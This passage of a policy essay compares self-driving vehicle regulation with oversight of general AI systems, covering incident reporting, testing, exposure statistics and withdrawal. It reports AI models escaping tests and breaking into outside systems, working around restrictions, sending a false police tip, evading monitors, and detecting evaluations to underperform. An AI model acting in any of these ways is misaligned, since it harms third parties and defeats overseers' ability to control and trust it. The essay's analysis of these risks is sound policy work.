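| Signs of a recall, suspension or removal | 57.5% |
| Discovery by internal monitoring | 5.0% |

These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The AI Act's articles on monitoring and incident reports cover high-risk systems and do not apply yet. A company may also have monitored its system or filed a report without any journalist mentioning it. The database probably misses many faults that companies found and fixed privately, so it likely overstates the share that outsiders discovered.

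Mumtaz and colleagues classed 21 of the 24 incidents that companies discovered through internal monitoring as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with about 24 of the other 456. They warn that the group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A bigger problem is that the comparison is partly circular. They counted how an incident was discovered as evidence of monitoring, so an incident that a company found itself was almost certain to be classed as compliant.

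The figure for recalls and removals is more useful, although a keyword search can fail to distinguish companies that withdrew a product from those whose critics wanted them to. It suggests that companies often act once harm is public. The vehicle cases suggest the same, and they also show whether the correction worked, which the study could not measure.

### Harm during testing

A check before sale would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's car killed her during a road test. General AI systems can also cause harm during testing, before such a check. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

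California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under that law, loss of control of a model counts if it results in injury or major property damage (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The federal crash order has much the same gap, since it did not cover Waymo cars that passed school buses without hitting anyone. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

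European law is unclear about models being tested before release. The AI Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. But the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory text, says companies should report serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and the Code covers the model's whole life. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that the Act did not cover a break-in by an unreleased model. SB 53 is clearer. It covers internal use and requires developers to send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

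*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that Anthropic's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

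In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since the previous October, so this happened in a later test of a released model, which even a perfect check at release would not have covered.

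OpenAI halted some of its own work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and then to release.

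These steps resemble California's two test phases for cars, but no authority has to agree before OpenAI takes the next one. The value of its safety cases also depends on when the argument begins. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most published work on safety cases for frontier AI is about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They argue that in aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are one part of the evidence. The events of 2026 strengthen their criticism, because a safety case for a finished model comes too late if the model can break into another company's systems during a test.

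The first time a general AI model can act on systems outside the company is equivalent to a vehicle's first day on a public road. This may come months before release, so a regulator that wants to check the model before the public is exposed would need to do so by then.

### Bounded use and measured exposure

An examiner can list much of what a robotaxi must handle, but nobody can list everything people will ask of a general AI agent. Ullrich and colleagues describe software that monitors whether the data a system receives still resemble its training data. They say engineers can respond to a mismatch by narrowing the conditions of use or changing the method. Narrowing the conditions of use is hard for a product that people buy because it can handle new requests.

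Limiting an agent's tools is easier than limiting its topics. A model that can write an email but cannot send one has far fewer ways to do harm, whatever the user asks. Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access in evaluations is similar to California's decision to keep Waymo off freeways. Both remove the setting in which the fault appeared and allow other operations to continue. Regulators of general AI systems can therefore already follow vehicle regulators in matching restrictions to known faults.

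Exposure data is weaker for both technologies, although Waymo publishes its mileage. None of the incident rules above requires developers to report how many tasks their agents perform. According to Uuk, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened. The count will mean little without the number of agent runs. California's first public summary is due from January 2027, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders will not be able to use it to compare companies.

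General AI systems build up exposure much faster than cars do. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that an agent takes a certain harmful action in fewer than one in 100 million tasks. By the rule of three, the agent must complete 300 million tasks without taking that action. A service that handles 10 million tasks a day would reach that number in a month, while a limited trial with 20,000 tasks a day would need 41 years. Small trials are therefore even worse at finding rare faults in AI than in cars, but a full release would reveal those faults quickly if anyone could recognise them.

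### Visible harm and a human benchmark

A crash is usually easy to notice and to trace to a vehicle. The Philadelphia tip, by contrast, looked like spam, and Anthropic took about two months to connect it with a test. Harm from an agent may also look like something a person could have done, such as a fraudulent invoice or a break-in with a stolen password. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated test environments, more often evaded a monitor that was shown only their actions.

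The lesson from Austin's school buses still applies despite this difference. The school district's cameras recorded what Waymo's cars did, so the public did not have to rely on the company's own monitoring. If AI agents identified themselves to the websites they visit, site owners could make similar reports. The European Commission has opened useful channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but someone has to suspect that AI was involved before they can complain.

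Testing is also less reliable when the system can recognise a test. The EU's Code lists, as a form of deception, a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately performing worse. Cars can have this problem too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, which researchers exposed by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Approval test results for AI also need to be compared with the system's behaviour in ordinary use.

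Driving has a human benchmark because millions of people do the same task on the same streets. Some uses of general AI have one too. For example, a company could compare the errors in tax returns prepared by a model with those in returns prepared by accountants. But there is no human rate for breaking into a website during an unrelated task, and when a criminal uses a model, the relevant comparison is with what the same criminal could do without it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the trend in earlier models and put it about seven months ahead in exploiting software flaws. That comparison measures progress, not how much damage is acceptable. The vehicle studies show that changing the benchmark can change the answer, so regulators of general AI should also choose one before they see the results.

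### Confinement and withdrawal

A city permit restricts a robotaxi to that city, but an online model can reach users in most countries on the day of its release, so a developer that wants to start small has to limit who gets access instead. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

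Early access to Mythos is the closest match in general AI to the staged permits for vehicles. It is better in one respect, because the organisations with early access could repair flaws before more people had a model capable of exploiting them. A small robotaxi fleet lets officials learn about the cars, but it doesn't make the streets safer for the larger fleet that follows. However, Anthropic chose the participants and decided when to widen access. Two months is also a short time to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed. Epoch found that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

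An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers can be withdrawn more quickly than a car, because the developer can switch off the service without having to reach each customer. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall of such a model would need a check on whether the remedy worked, just as a car recall does.

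The methods that worked on Cruise and Waymo after their vehicles were on the road do not work on an AI model that people have downloaded or stolen. Theft was a realistic concern in 2024, when Belfield wrote that no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates or its own insiders. If a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are to be made public, any check has to happen before they are published.

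### Failures that happen together

The crash studies treat each crash as a separate event. That assumption is weaker for robotaxis that run the same software. In Wuhan, for example, about a hundred Baidu cars stopped together. The assumption is weaker still for general AI models, because the same flaw can appear in millions of conversations at once, and one user can tell others how to trigger it.

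If each machine in a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 has one chance in 10,000 of failing on a given day, independently of the others, about one fails every day, and a regulator has about 365 failures a year to learn from. If instead the only fault is a shared one, with one chance in 10,000 each day of making every machine fail, the average is still one failure a day, but there is a 96 per cent chance that a year passes without any. With the shared fault, the regulator would see no failures until the day all the machines failed.

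Shared faults also make test results less informative. By the rule of three, a million successful tasks would put the failure rate below three in a million. But if the tasks are of 1,000 kinds, each repeated 1,000 times, and all repetitions of the same kind succeed or fail together, the developer has only 1,000 independent results, and the limit is three in a thousand. Crash rates and harm reports are therefore poor evidence about simultaneous failures in self-driving vehicles or general AI systems. Limiting how many copies run the same version and rehearsing a complete shutdown would help more than additional months of good results.

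### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy provided a rare natural experiment on a general AI system. Its data protection authority announced on 31 March that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding age checks, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data. Other European countries kept access throughout, so they could serve as a comparison group.

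The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the suspension in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. Using a difference-in-differences method, they estimated that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered.

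They also studied evasion by comparing Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to follow Italy's earlier path as closely as possible. Italy had a significant rise, relative to this mix, in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, according to data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Neither measure shows directly how many people returned to ChatGPT, but the timing makes it likely that many tried.

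The first result has not held up in its simple form. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italian developers produced more and better work for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the effect varies so much with the sample and the measure, it is weak evidence about the economic cost of suspending a model. The evidence on evasion is probably stronger, and it fits the difference between a website and a car, since a proxy server can get users around a block on a website but not around a ban on robotaxis.

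Neither paper measured whether the suspension made anyone safer. It lasted four weeks, so a fall in privacy violations would have been nearly impossible to detect. OpenAI also gave users elsewhere in Europe its new way to object, so comparing Italy with France would miss a lasting benefit. Still, the authority got changes within a month by withholding access to a market, much as Germany and France did when Tesla needed their votes.

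### How far to trust the comparison

The best argument for applying the vehicle evidence to general AI systems is that its most informative parts concern people and organisations. Regulators of both technologies have learned of failures from news reports or company blogs, and they depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Companies have the same reasons to delay bad news whichever technology they make. The technologies are also becoming more alike, since some driving systems now consist of a single trained model, and retraining can change either kind of system in ways its developers did not intend. Self-driving vehicles also have independent crash reports, records of distance driven and rules that differ from place to place, and no other AI product has comparable evidence.

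The best argument against applying the vehicle evidence to general AI is that society could survive the vehicle failures and learn from them. Releasing first and correcting later worked tolerably for Waymo because each mistake was small and each day's driving produced more evidence. If general AI's worst failure is a single catastrophe, there may be no chance to apply its lessons. Ten years of watching robotaxis improve could then give a regulator unjustified confidence about general AI.

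Defenders of the comparison can reply that most harm from general AI is ordinary, such as bad advice, fraud and damaged data, and that regulators need a method for those cases too. They can leave catastrophic risks to rules modelled on those for nuclear plants or dangerous biological experiments, as Belfield proposes. But the same model can give bad tax advice and help with a cyberattack, so regulators cannot simply sort models by type of risk, though they may be able to sort capabilities that way. Fable 5's safeguards, which pass some requests to a weaker model, are an attempt to do this, but they depend on recognising the dangerous requests.

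Critics also point to deliberate misuse. Few people try to make a robotaxi crash, but many try to defeat a model's safeguards, and they adapt to each correction. A test based on past incidents would suit a Waymo car that has entered closed lanes, but it would go out of date faster for a chatbot. It would still be worth running, because a model that fails to resist known attacks is unlikely to resist new ones.

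Type approval would also be hard to copy for general AI systems because it is slow. The Dutch authority spent more than 18 months on Tesla's system, while Anthropic took about two months to go from restricting one model to selling another of the same class. Regulators could keep pace with frequent releases by auditing the developer's procedures, as the Netherlands has proposed for carmakers. But the vehicle evidence is thinnest for such audits, because nobody has yet shown that the carmakers with the best audits have the fewest crashes.
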